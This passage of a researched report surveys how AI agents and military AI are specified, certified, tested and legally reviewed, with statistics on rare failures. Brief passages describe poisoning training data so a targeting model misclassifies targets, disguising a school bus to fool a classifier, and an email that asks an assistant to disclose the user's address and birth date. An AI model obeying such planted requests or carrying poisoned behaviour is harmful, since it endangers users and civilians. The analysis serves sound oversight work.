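| Five user personas crossed with six kinds of scenario | 33% | 53% |
| Role, industry and eight passages of text from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| The full structured ontology, with 30% of its regulations held back | 48% | 40% |

The main result is the gap between the ontology (48.3%) and the personas (33.1%). The gap was 14.4 points when Qwen 2.5 wrote the scenarios instead, and 11.2 points when Gemma 4 did.

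The evidence for the ontology's other leads on coverage is weaker. Comparing many pairs will sometimes turn up a difference by chance, so Tuan and Sanyal applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison. After the correction, neither the 7.7-point lead over the bare prompt nor the 3.7-point lead over the text passages was statistically significant. The judge did rate the ontology's scenarios as more specific to the industry, but a developer who pastes the relevant regulations into a prompt might get about the same coverage for much less work. The ontology's scenarios also exposed the fewest planted faults, although the differences in fault detection were not statistically significant.

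These results all evaluate the tests, not the agents. Even the best method left more than half of the legal requirements untested, but Tuan and Sanyal's own standard for certifying an agent requires 95% coverage. Tuan also founded the company that develops the platform in the study, and one author designed both the ontology and the checklist used as the answer key. The paper discloses both facts and reports the unfavorable comparisons in full.

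### A certificate for one version

An agent that passes its scenarios would receive a Trust Certificate, a signed file containing the envelope, the scenarios, the results and a verdict. A proposed deployment gate would enforce the verdict by allowing deployment at a pass rate of at least 95%, requiring a person's authorization between 80% and 95%, and blocking deployment below 80%. Tuan and Sanyal describe these thresholds as illustrative, and no agent in the pilot reached 95%.

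A pass rate is poorly suited to enforcing a rule that an agent must never break, because an agent that fails one scenario in twenty is approved even if it failed by telling a suspect about a report. Hsu and colleagues avoid this by setting floors, conditions an agent must meet whatever its average score, and they give no profile to an agent that fails a safety floor.

The better idea in the certificate is to tie the signature to one combination of code, model version and ontology version, so that a change to any of them voids the certificate. Under a similar rule for cars, Waymo's August 2025 software release would have triggered new checks.

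An operator that rents a model may not learn of every change to it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company unintentionally lowered the "extended" thinking setting for GPT-5.2 in January 2026 and restored it on February 4. A certificate that identified the model only as GPT-5.2 would have remained valid throughout.

### Profiles for agents in banks

In Hsu and colleagues' September 2026 draft, an Agent Reliability Profile covers the whole deployed system, including the model, tools, credentials and surrounding software. Each profile contains one falsifiable claim, that the system works reliably under a stated level of autonomy, operational design domain, set of action classes and set of controls.

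The domain axis comes from driving, but here it covers the use case, the data, the scope of operation, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. The draft lists 52 candidate use cases, from mortgage origination to the repair of failed wire transfers, and leaves the list open because banks will keep finding new ones. A standard can set the form of an entry, but each institution has to write the content for its own agents.

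Actions have their own axis, with twelve classes from A1 (reading data) to A12 (creating other agents). The draft mostly orders them by how hard they are to reverse. Drafting a memo is A3, contacting a customer is A7 and moving funds is A9. A profile must list prohibited classes as well as permitted ones.

One worked example is an agent that sorts money-laundering alerts for a retail bank:

- **Domain.** Alerts about rapid movement of funds and about structuring, which means splitting transactions to stay below a reporting threshold. Terrorist financing, sanctions evasion and other jurisdictions are out of scope.
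- **Permitted.** Read case data, analyze it, draft a narrative, recommend a decision.
- **Prohibited.** File a report, close a case, freeze an account, contact a customer or third party, share customer data outside the case.
- **Controls.** An analyst approves every decision; access to customer data is read-only; the system keeps a full record.
- **Validity.** One month, or until a material change to the model, tools, controls or types of alert.

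This agent works in the same field as Tuan and Sanyal's analyst, but only theirs is allowed to file reports. Both envelopes are well formed, so an envelope's form doesn't determine how much authority an agent should have, and the bank and its regulator still have to decide that.

The draft is unusually demanding about human approval. An agent belongs in tier T2 only if people really review its proposals. If the logs show that reviewers approve everything within seconds, Hsu and colleagues would reclassify the agent as T3, regardless of its configuration file. They suggest occasionally inserting harmless but wrong proposals, and blocking them before they take effect, to measure how many the reviewers catch. The remote worker's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin shows why this is worth measuring.

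Evidence comes at three levels. At Level 1 the bank compiles its own documents and settings, at Level 2 it runs tests on the agent, and at Level 3 an independent assessor runs them. Each axis gets its own level, and the headline level is the lowest of the four, so that thorough testing of the controls can't hide an untested domain. Even Level 1 can reveal a mismatch, such as a policy that limits an agent to read-only access when its credentials allow it to write.

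This proposal has no results yet. The draft's first milestone is for two institutions to describe the same deployment in the same words, and nobody knows whether they will.

### Specifications in prose

Developers of general models have mostly described good conduct in ordinary language instead. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) combines rules that nobody can override with defaults that users or developers can change. The company updates it often; the August 2026 revision added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

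OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, from highest to lowest: Root, System, Developer, User, Guideline. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. If a user asks for help building a bomb, the request conflicts with a hard rule at the Root level, so the model should refuse. If a user asks the model to insult them in fun, the request conflicts only with a low-ranking default against abuse, so the model should generally comply. The ranking resembles the rulebooks for self-driving cars, except that a language model must interpret each rule as well as rank it.

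OpenAI's document lists considerations to weigh when no rule settles the matter. An agent should avoid irreversible actions and keep its actions in proportion to the goal, while balancing this caution against finishing the task quickly and well. The document also gives examples of compliant and non-compliant answers. In one, a model asked for a business plan for a tobacco company should write the plan without first asking the user to justify the business ethically.

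Since September 2025 the Model Spec has also included principles for agents. An agent should act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, and it should minimize and disclose irreversible side effects. These principles correspond to the permitted actions of an envelope, but the specific actions have to be specified in each conversation.

Anthropic publishes a comparable document, called a constitution, for its Claude models. The January 2026 version has a short list of hard constraints and an order of priorities for resolving conflicts. Most of the text explains Anthropic's reasons, because the company generally prefers cultivating the model's judgment to giving it detailed rules. Explaining the reason for a rule may help the model handle cases that the rule's author never imagined. Relying on judgment also makes it harder for an outsider to establish that the model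 has violated the constitution.

OpenAI argues for detailed written rules because "be helpful and safe" leaves the trade-offs open, and greater intelligence doesn't reveal which trade-off people want. A published rule also lets a user tell whether an odd answer is a fault or a choice. These are persuasive reasons to have a document, but they don't make it an envelope. An envelope is a claim about a system that is ready for release, while OpenAI states that the Model Spec is a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of what its models do, and that it describes the model and not the whole product. A Model Spec can therefore supply the rules for an envelope, but not the tolerated failure rate or the evidence.

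### How closely models follow the prose

*SpecEval* (2025) describes an automated audit of how well 16 models from six developers adhere to developers' specifications. Software turned the statements in the specifications into 2,360 test prompts, and language models judged the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on a version of Claude's constitution that predates the January 2026 one. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation and on giving legal, medical or other regulated advice.

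OpenAI has since published its own test. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, divided the Model Spec into 225 specific clauses and wrote 596 short conversations to test them, with help from GPT-5. In one conversation, the developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, so a compliant model writes just one when the user asks for three to choose from.

A grading model received the Model Spec, the conversation and a short note on what compliance meant in that case, then scored the answer from 1 to 7. Guo and Wolfe took the median of five scores and counted 6 or 7 as compliant.

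| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

GPT-5 Thinking was the grader and also ranked first. That may be a coincidence, but a model could plausibly favor its own reading of an ambiguous clause. A second grader from another company would help settle this. Guo and Wolfe note that some of the improvement since GPT-4o is an artifact, because OpenAI changed the Model Spec after training the older models.

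These percentages are not failure rates for any real use. The prompts are not weighted by how often such requests occur or how much harm a bad answer would do, so a minor violation, such as writing one haiku too many, counts as much as dangerous advice. With fewer than three prompts per clause on average, the test can show that a model breaks a rule but gives little evidence that violations are rare. Guo and Wolfe used everyday, text-only requests and did not include adversarial prompts or agents using tools, which matter most for an assistant with access to a bank account.

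A person or model with the full text of a specification can still apply it wrongly. To check the grading notes, the researchers had people label sample answers to each prompt as compliant or not, then compared these labels with the grader's verdicts. When the two disagreed, the cause might be the note, the grader's interpretation or the human label. The Model Spec alone should in principle have been enough to grade an answer, but the extra notes made the grading more accurate.

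Outsiders can run such tests too. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes between evidence about a model's behavior and evidence about how its developer works. Anyone with access to the model can collect the first kind by observing it, while the second depends on what the developer discloses. GovAI finds significant gaps in what exists today.

### One rule in four forms

The assistant's first rule was never to email personal data to anyone not on an approved list. Suppose the plumber is not on the list, and the user types, "Ask the plumber to come on Tuesday afternoon." The assistant has read the user's calendar and drafts, "She has dialysis until noon, so any time after one is fine."

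An assessor using Khlaaf's categories might have foreseen this, since health status is one of the protected characteristics and the mailbox is one of the assets. The assessor would then have recorded it in a hazard table with a severity and a suggested mitigation. A developer might build a check after reading the entry, but the entry itself can't stop the message.

The rule is a safety property in Tuan and Sanyal's tuple, and a run that includes this email violates it. Code can compare the plumber's address with the list. A judge has to decide whether "dialysis" reveals a medical condition, because the sentence contains no pattern, such as an account number, that a program could match.

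A profile like the one Hsu and colleagues propose would put the email in class A7, external communication, along with harmless messages such as one to a plumber. An operator could prohibit the whole class and let the assistant only write drafts. This is easy to check from the assistant's permissions, but the user has to click to send each message. The operator could instead add a narrower prohibition, like the one on sharing customer data outside a case, but would again need a judge to enforce it.

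A prose specification handles the dialysis sentence most naturally. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* includes the rule "Protect people's privacy" in its summary of the first Model Spec. A capable model can apply this rule to a medical appointment that no one thought to list. It can also infer that the user would want the plumber to know why they were unavailable that morning.

| Form | What it can express about the rule | Who can check it |
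|---|---|---|
| Khlaaf's categories | Whose data might leak, by what route and how badly it would hurt | A panel of assessors, before release; it gives no verdict on a single email |
| Tuan and Sanyal's tuple | A condition that every step of a run must meet | Anyone with the full record, plus a judge for the content |
| Hsu and colleagues' profile | Permitted and prohibited kinds of action, the controls, and when the claim expires | The operator, or an independent assessor with access to the deployed system |
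| Prose specification | The purpose of the rule, its exceptions and its rank among other rules | Anyone can read it and try prompts, but graders may disagree about the answers |

The plumber also needs the user's home address, which is personal data by most definitions, so the strict rule blocks it too and the plumber can't come to fix the leak. If privacy were only a default, the user could override it by asking, but the assistant would have to be sure that the request came from the user. An incoming email may contain the line "please reply with your address and date of birth". OpenAI's October 2025 revision allows models, in some cases, to treat a tool's output as having implicit authority if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The assistant would also have to judge whether an email from a stranger qualifies.

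The user could instead put the plumber on the approved list, which a program can check without judgment. But the envelope as written would then also allow the message about dialysis.

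## Legal review of new weapons under Article 36

Developers can ignore the envelopes for bank agents and chatbots, which are proposals or company policies. But Article 36 of a treaty adopted in 1977 requires most governments to determine, before their forces use a new weapon, whether its use would be legal. Reviewers have decades of practice with missiles and ammunition, but far less with software that changes from month to month.

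### What the treaty requires, and of whom

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions protects civilians and other victims of wars between states. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The weapon has to stay out of service if its use would be illegal in all circumstances, and the reviewers have to restrict its use if it would be illegal only in some.

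Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, reads the obligation broadly. Because Article 36 covers the "study" of a new weapon, the obligation begins before there is anything to test, although an early review can be brief. A state that buys a weapon must review it even if the seller or another government has already approved it, since the buyer may plan to use it in a way that neither considered. Reviewers must also apply all the international law that binds their state. For example, a system for watching a whole city may comply with the law of war but violate the right to privacy.

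More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review their weapons. The treaty prescribes no procedure, so a state may assign reviews to a standing committee or to a single official. Most states that conduct reviews keep the results secret.

The United States and Israel have not joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that contains Article 36. The article would still bind them if it had become customary international law, which forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The low number of reviews is evidence that it has not. Both countries review weapons, but the US does so as a matter of policy and explicitly denies that Article 36 is customary law, while Israel praises reviews without calling them a duty.

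Buchan finds another legal basis in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which every state must "respect and ensure respect" for the law of war. He thinks this requires a narrower review, conducted just before the weapon enters service and covering only the law of war. Goussac and Liivoja also rely on Article 1 in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, a July 2026 post on the law blog Opinio Juris, but they see an advantage in its not being limited to weapons or to the period before use, which makes it suitable for software that changes after delivery.

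The US process dates from 1974, three years before the Protocol. Just Security's *"Precision Strike Missiles" (PrSMs) in Iran War* describes the process, and its author reviewed new weapons for the Army from 2016 to 2023. An Army regulation calls for a legal review early in development and a final one before the first production contract. The author knows of weapons that reached troops without any review. In those cases, reviewers' practice was to review the weapon as soon as they found out.

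### Deciding what to review

A weapon is an instrument for attacks, meaning acts of violence against an enemy. Some states count software that deletes data or disables a network as a weapon. Many also review the "weapon system", which includes any sensor or program integral to the attack. Buchan gives the example of Israel's Iron Dome, which detects incoming rockets, predicts whether they will hit populated areas and selects which to shoot down. He treats all of it as one weapon system because the process runs from detection to interception without interruption.

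A "means of warfare" is equipment, other than a weapon, that directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan reads this definition to include a program that helps officers find targets, but not a navigation aid or a program that maps terrain. A "method of warfare" is a general way of using weapons, such as bombing from high altitude or sending drones in swarms. A state could therefore approve a drone and still have to review a plan to release 200 of them together.

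### Three questions about one missile

The request for a US review includes a description of the weapon, its intended use and its expected effects, with supporting tests and computer models. The reviewer then considers three questions, which Just Security applies to the Precision Strike Missile, a ground-launched missile that the US first used in combat in the 2026 Iran war. Just Security has no access to the Army's review and relies on public information.

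| Question | Facts about the missile | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it belong to a banned class, such as poison or blinding lasers? | It has a single explosive warhead and releases no smaller bombs | No |
| Is its intended use calculated to cause unnecessary suffering? | It scatters tungsten pellets, as comparable US weapons do, and flies at least 499 km, against 300 km for its predecessor | No, if data on wounds confirm the comparison |
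| Is it inherently indiscriminate? | It flies to exact coordinates, and early reports put its typical error below one meter | No, but the spread of the pellets may rule out populated areas |

Every weapon injures people, so the test of unnecessary suffering is comparative. The reviewer considers whether the injury is manifestly disproportionate to the military need and whether lawful weapons already in use cause similar wounds. A weapon is indiscriminate if nobody can direct it at a military target with reasonable assurance, or if its effects are so random that it is about as likely to hit civilians as soldiers.

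The accuracy figure is a "circular error probable", the radius within which half the missiles land. If the errors follow a bell curve in each direction, a missile with a circular error probable of one meter will land within two meters about 94% of the time. This accuracy doesn't limit the harm to people nearby, because the pellets travel much farther than two meters. The reviewer also needs the pellets' radius, which Just Security could not find in public sources.

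Passing all three tests doesn't make every use of the missile lawful. The review covers normal or expected use, and a commander can still aim an approved missile at a school. The *New York Times* reported that one of these missiles may have hit a sports hall and a school in the Iranian city of Lamerd. Local officials said that this strike and others nearby killed at least 21 people. US Central Command denied striking the buildings and said video of the strike was consistent with an Iranian cruise missile.

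### Approval with conditions

A review can approve a weapon for some uses only, as incendiary weapons show. No treaty or customary rule bans them altogether, but Buchan argues that using them against people would violate the rule on unnecessary suffering. A reviewer could therefore approve an autonomous incendiary weapon for use only against unoccupied structures and vehicles. This condition is easy to write, but the weapon's users still need a way to tell whether a target is occupied.

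Other rules depend almost entirely on circumstances. Distinction requires soldiers to aim at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and precaution requires feasible steps to reduce that harm. A lawyer in a ministry can't apply these rules to an attack that hasn't been planned. Buchan therefore describes review as a "dyadic process", in which the reviewer identifies where the weapon makes compliance difficult and passes this to the commander as conditions or guidance.

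His example is an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that selects and engages its own targets. In tests it distinguishes fighters from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer gives commanders a checklist so that they deploy the vehicle only in the conditions where it performed well.

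That checklist is very close to an operational design domain (ODD) for a self-driving car. The main difference is that a robotaxi has to detect for itself that the rain is too heavy, while the armed vehicle depends on a commander to read the checklist and keep to it. A developer could also program the limits on speed and terrain into the armed vehicle, which would help if it lost contact with its commander during a storm.

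Neither document specifies an acceptable failure rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vehicle mistakes 2 in 1,000 civilians for fighters in good conditions and 60 in 1,000 in bad ones. Even in good conditions, it would select about ten civilians as targets on a patrol that passes 5,000 of them. A reviewer would surely rule out use in bad conditions, but Article 36 contains no threshold for deciding whether 2 in 1,000 is acceptable.

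A reviewer might require the vehicle to do at least as well as a trained soldier, but someone would then have to measure how often soldiers make the same mistake in the same conditions. Two states could review identical test results under the same treaty and reach opposite decisions, and because reviews are secret, outsiders might never find out.

### Why machine learning strains the review

A reviewer has to foresee what a weapon will do. Physics makes this easier for a missile, because a warhead that scatters pellets over a certain radius in ten tests will do much the same in the eleventh. A neural network, however, can pass every test for reasons its developers don't understand, and Buchan warns that the network's compliance may then be "more luck than judgement". For instance, if all the military trucks in the test images stood on sand, the network might have learned to recognize sand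 instead of trucks.

An enemy will also try to make the system fail. Buchan mentions altering a school bus so that a classifier mistakes it for a military transport. Goussac and Liivoja add that someone could tamper with the training data so that the model misclassifies certain targets, and tests under normal conditions might not reveal this. A test set drawn from past operations cannot include tricks the enemy has not yet invented.

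Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to restrict it to defensive use, to stable environments, or to direct human control at all times. If those restrictions aren't possible or aren't enough, the state can't deploy the system. Applied strictly, this standard would keep many neural networks out of targeting, since nobody can fully explain them. In practice, a reviewer will probably accept good test results in a narrow setting, such as shooting down rockets over empty sea.

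The company that built the system usually has most of the evidence reviewers need. Goussac and Liivoja list trade secrets, fear of liability and the shortage of technical experts among reviewers as obstacles to getting it. The state still has the legal duty to review the weapon even when it can't see the training data. A ministry that wants test records would do well to require them in the contract, because the supplier has little reason to hand them over after the sale.

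### Weapons that change after approval

States traditionally review a weapon before it enters service, and the approval lasts because the weapon stays the same. Goussac and Liivoja observe in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that buying some military AI is more like buying a service than goods, because the supplier keeps changing it. If a supplier updates its software every month and a review takes three months, the reviewed version will be about three releases old by the time it is approved.

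Article 36 applies only to "new" weapons, so reviewers need a test for when an update creates one. Buchan would require a new review after a material change. Software that passively defends a military network needs another review if it gains the ability to pursue attackers into their own networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not. An unmodified weapon can also need a new review because the state's legal obligations have changed.

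The question of when a modified weapon needs a new legal review arose earlier with cyber weapons, which operators often rewrite for a particular target. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano recommend a standard from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an experts' guide to the law of cyber operations. This standard calls for a new review after "significant changes", but not after minor changes that don't alter operational effects. Vestner and Borgesano concede that the two kinds of change are hard to distinguish.

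Deciding which updates need a new review is even harder with machine learning, because the size of a code change doesn't reliably predict how much the system's behavior will change. A weapons reviewer who read only the list of changes might have called the Waymo software release that caused the school bus violations minor. It would be better for the state to run a fixed set of tests on every update and conduct a full review whenever the results shift by more than a stated amount.

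Vestner and Borgesano also describe how Germany reviews cyber tools while planning an operation, as part of its duty to take precautions. They suggest the same model for AI. This helps because the lawyer knows the actual target and setting. But Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers in the field have the expertise to review complex AI, or can reach the engineers who do.

Some weapons could keep learning while in use. Australia plans to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons throughout their service life, and Vestner and Borgesano think that repeated reviews may be necessary even during active hostilities. Buchan argues that Article 36 does not require continuous review, because only a material change makes a weapon new. The disagreement may matter less than it seems, because if a weapon's own learning alters which people it selects as targets, that is surely a material change.

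A more basic limit of repeated review is that it detects unlawful behavior only after the weapon has learned it. A weapon that attacks ten targets a day and is reviewed every 30 days will make 300 attacks between reviews. This may be tolerable if the weapon can learn only how to compensate for recoil. If it can also learn which vehicles count as military, it may destroy an ambulance before anyone notices the error. The state then has to either set limits before deployment on what the weapon can learn, or switch off learning in the field, retrain the model at home and review the new version before sending it out.

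### Maven and the definition of a weapon

A decision-support system may escape review altogether, because it only gives people information and leaves the attack to them. This gap became important in the US campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, a data and decision-support program, to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons for attacking them. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted in March that the exact use was unclear.

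Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports that US Central Command counted 1,000 targets struck on the opening day and more than 13,000 by April 9. The first day's strikes averaged one target every 86 seconds, but officers may have selected and checked many of the targets before the war began, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each one. If a proper check takes one person half an hour, checking a thousand targets takes 500 hours, or one 12-hour shift for about 42 people.

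One strike that day hit a primary school in the city of Minab. Klare says it killed more than 170 people, mostly students, and cites a *New York Times* report that a US investigation had found the United States responsible. Newsweek's November 2026 article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* says the strike killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. It remains unknown what part, if any, Maven played in the strike.

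Whether Article 36 would cover such a system depends on the definition of "means of warfare". Buchan classifies three Israeli systems as means of warfare because they help officers find people and buildings to attack, even though people make the final decision. One of them, Lavender, reportedly marks suspected members of armed groups as potential targets. By the same reasoning, Maven is also a means of warfare, and a state party to the treaty would have to review it.

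US policy suggests the opposite answer. Buchan notes that the US reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and a 1979 Army regulation limited a weapon system to components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect". A program that ranks targets on a screen has no such effect. The Pentagon may have reviewed Maven anyway, but it does not publish its weapons reviews.

Goussac and Liivoja favor a functional approach that avoids the argument over categories. A state identifies what a system does and reviews any function that international law regulates. The law of war regulates the choice of targets in detail, so a program that proposes targets would need a review whatever its label. This approach seems better for AI because it removes the incentive to split a weapon into a harmless-looking program and a person who presses a button.

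A system outside Article 36 is still subject to other law. Protocol I requires attackers to verify their targets, and Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike* connects this duty with the use of AI decision support. But the duty applies to each attack, so it can't replace a check made before the software enters service. If the reports of outdated intelligence are correct, a maximum age for the information behind each target would have been a useful condition. Ordinary code could enforce it by blocking any proposed target whose latest image was more than, say, 30 days old.

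### A mission envelope for command agents

Militaries are now buying agents that do more than rank targets. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, whose AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether current test methods can support such promises. (Command and control means the planning and direction of military forces.)

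A review of 240 documented testing practices found eight assumptions behind them, all of which hold less well for agents. For instance, testers assume they can specify a system's inputs, but an agent chooses its own sources. They also assume the deployed system will match the one they tested, but an agent that keeps a memory changes as it works. As a result, completing every required test can still provide little evidence about how the agent will behave in service.

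In one scenario, three agents separately plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan is sound on its own, but the plans assume different positions and timetables for the same forces. Testing each agent separately can't reveal this fault, because it appears only when the plans are combined.

Richard and colleagues conclude that broad claims about such systems cannot be supported but narrower ones may be. The first they propose is a "bounded mission envelope", in which the agent is trusted for a particular role, such as advising or planning, under stated assumptions. Testers would sample scenarios from the declared space and report how much of it they had covered, as car makers do with an operational design domain (ODD). Another narrow claim is that software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before the agent can commit to them.

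Richard and colleagues point out that a car maker can list weather, road types and speeds in advance, while conditions on a contested battlefield are hard to list this way. An enemy, unlike the weather, can also try to push an agent out of its domain. For example, an enemy who learns that an agent was tested only with reliable radio links has a good reason to jam the radio. The paper suggests that future work adapt methods like Tuan and Sanyal's to generate hostile scenarios too.

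The paper raises the same concern as Hsu and colleagues, that human approval can become a formality, and recommends recording how often officers reject a proposal and why. It also proposes expiry conditions for test evidence, so that permission to use an agent lapses unless someone renews it.

Like Article 36, the proposal does not specify an acceptable failure rate. Testers measure how the agent behaves, and the authority that deploys it decides whether that behavior is acceptable.

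### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

National reviewers apply existing law, so they can't settle how much human control the law should require or which uses of AI it should ban. This is partly why Goussac and Liivoja call reviews "essential but insufficient". States have discussed both questions for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons and whose members decide by consensus.

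On September 4, 2026, the convention's expert group agreed on a set of elements for a possible international instrument. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarized them in an automatic meeting transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They include a requirement for human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and a requirement that users can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. This last element would strengthen a reviewer's position when nobody can explain a system. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute.

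The convention's members met in November to decide what to do with this text. Austria and six other states led a push for a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it. The US preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law was sufficient. The conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterward whether it will be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

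Even a binding treaty might leave out systems like Maven. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft from the expert group, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A program that proposes a target and waits for an officer's approval doesn't fit that description, even if the officer approves every proposal within seconds.

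## What testing before release can show about rare failures

Although Article 36 sets no acceptable failure rate, the envelope for the email and payments assistant requires 95% confidence that at most 1 in 1,000 episodes will send personal data to an unapproved recipient. Testers can support a claim that the assistant meets this limit by counting failures in test runs, but they need more runs when the failure is rarer.

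### The bound for zero failures

Suppose every run fails with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. After a clean test, the developer can reject any value of $p$ that would have given such a record less than a 5% chance. The highest value left is the 95% upper limit:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

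The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If a system completes 1,000 independent test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%. A system with that rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 1,000 runs are too few to tell which. A system that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure.

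| Tolerated failure rate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

The assistant therefore needs about 3,000 clean episodes. A test of 4,700 episodes with one failure would also support the claim, but only if the developer chose that length beforehand. Adding runs until the total looks good gives a bad system extra chances to pass. A developer who repairs the fault has a new system and must restart the count. If the software that checks the emails misses one leak in five, the limit on the failure rate after a clean test rises by a quarter.

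The classic statement of the problem is *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred test cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. A real fleet will eventually have fatal crashes, and Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a rate like this one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough for the same comparison.

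These calculations use only the car's mileage. In a December 2025 mailing-list thread, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one researcher objected that developers always take precautions that already justify some confidence in a car, so it is more realistic to calculate how much the driving adds to that confidence. For example, suppose a system either never fails or fails on average once in 1,000 runs. An engineer who starts 90% sure that it never fails can be 96% sure after 1,000 runs without a failure, but one who starts 50% sure can be only 73% sure. The researcher accepts that the result depends heavily on the starting confidence and that strong claims remain hard to prove.

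### From one step to a whole episode

An agent can break a rule at any step, so a small failure rate per step can become a large one per episode. If each of $H$ steps fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^H$$

If a system fails on 0.1% of steps and the failures are independent, about 18% of 200-step episodes will contain at least one failure. To keep the episode failure rate at 1 in 1,000, the step failure rate would have to be about 1 in 200,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the step rate is below that limit requires about 600,000 steps without a failure. That is 3,000 episodes, the same number needed to test the episode rate directly, so counting steps instead of episodes doesn't reduce the amount of testing.

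Steps are not really independent, since each builds on what the agent has already done. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, studied runs of up to 50 steps and found that errors at different steps were correlated. The formula can therefore be wrong in either direction. If failures come in bursts of ten, a failure rate of 0.1% per step affects only 2% of 200-step episodes. But if early mistakes cause later ones, a rate measured in short tests will be too low for long episodes. Lin and colleagues also found that agents' overconfidence sometimes appeared only late in a run, and that averaging over all the steps hid it. It is safer to test whole episodes of the length expected in use and count each as a single trial.

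### Why one success is weak evidence of the next

A successful run shows that an agent can complete a task but gives little information about how often it will. Researchers therefore report both pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, the chance that three runs picked at random from those ten were all successes is 47%.

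Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a collection of tasks on a desktop computer. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. On the remaining 42%, a single run would have recorded a success or a failure more or less by luck. They also ran three models three times per task:

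| Model | Average success in one run | Success in all three runs | Success in all three, with clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58% | 45% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 61% | 67% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 51% | 36% | 38% |

The clearer instructions spelled out what the scoring program would check, so some of the unreliability came from vague tasks. Removing the model's randomness did not eliminate the rest. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set the temperature to zero and used routines that give the same scores whatever the batch size. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 12.5% to 18% for one smaller model but fell from 22% to 17% for another. Cosmetic changes to the computer's environment reduced Claude's share from 61% to 56%.

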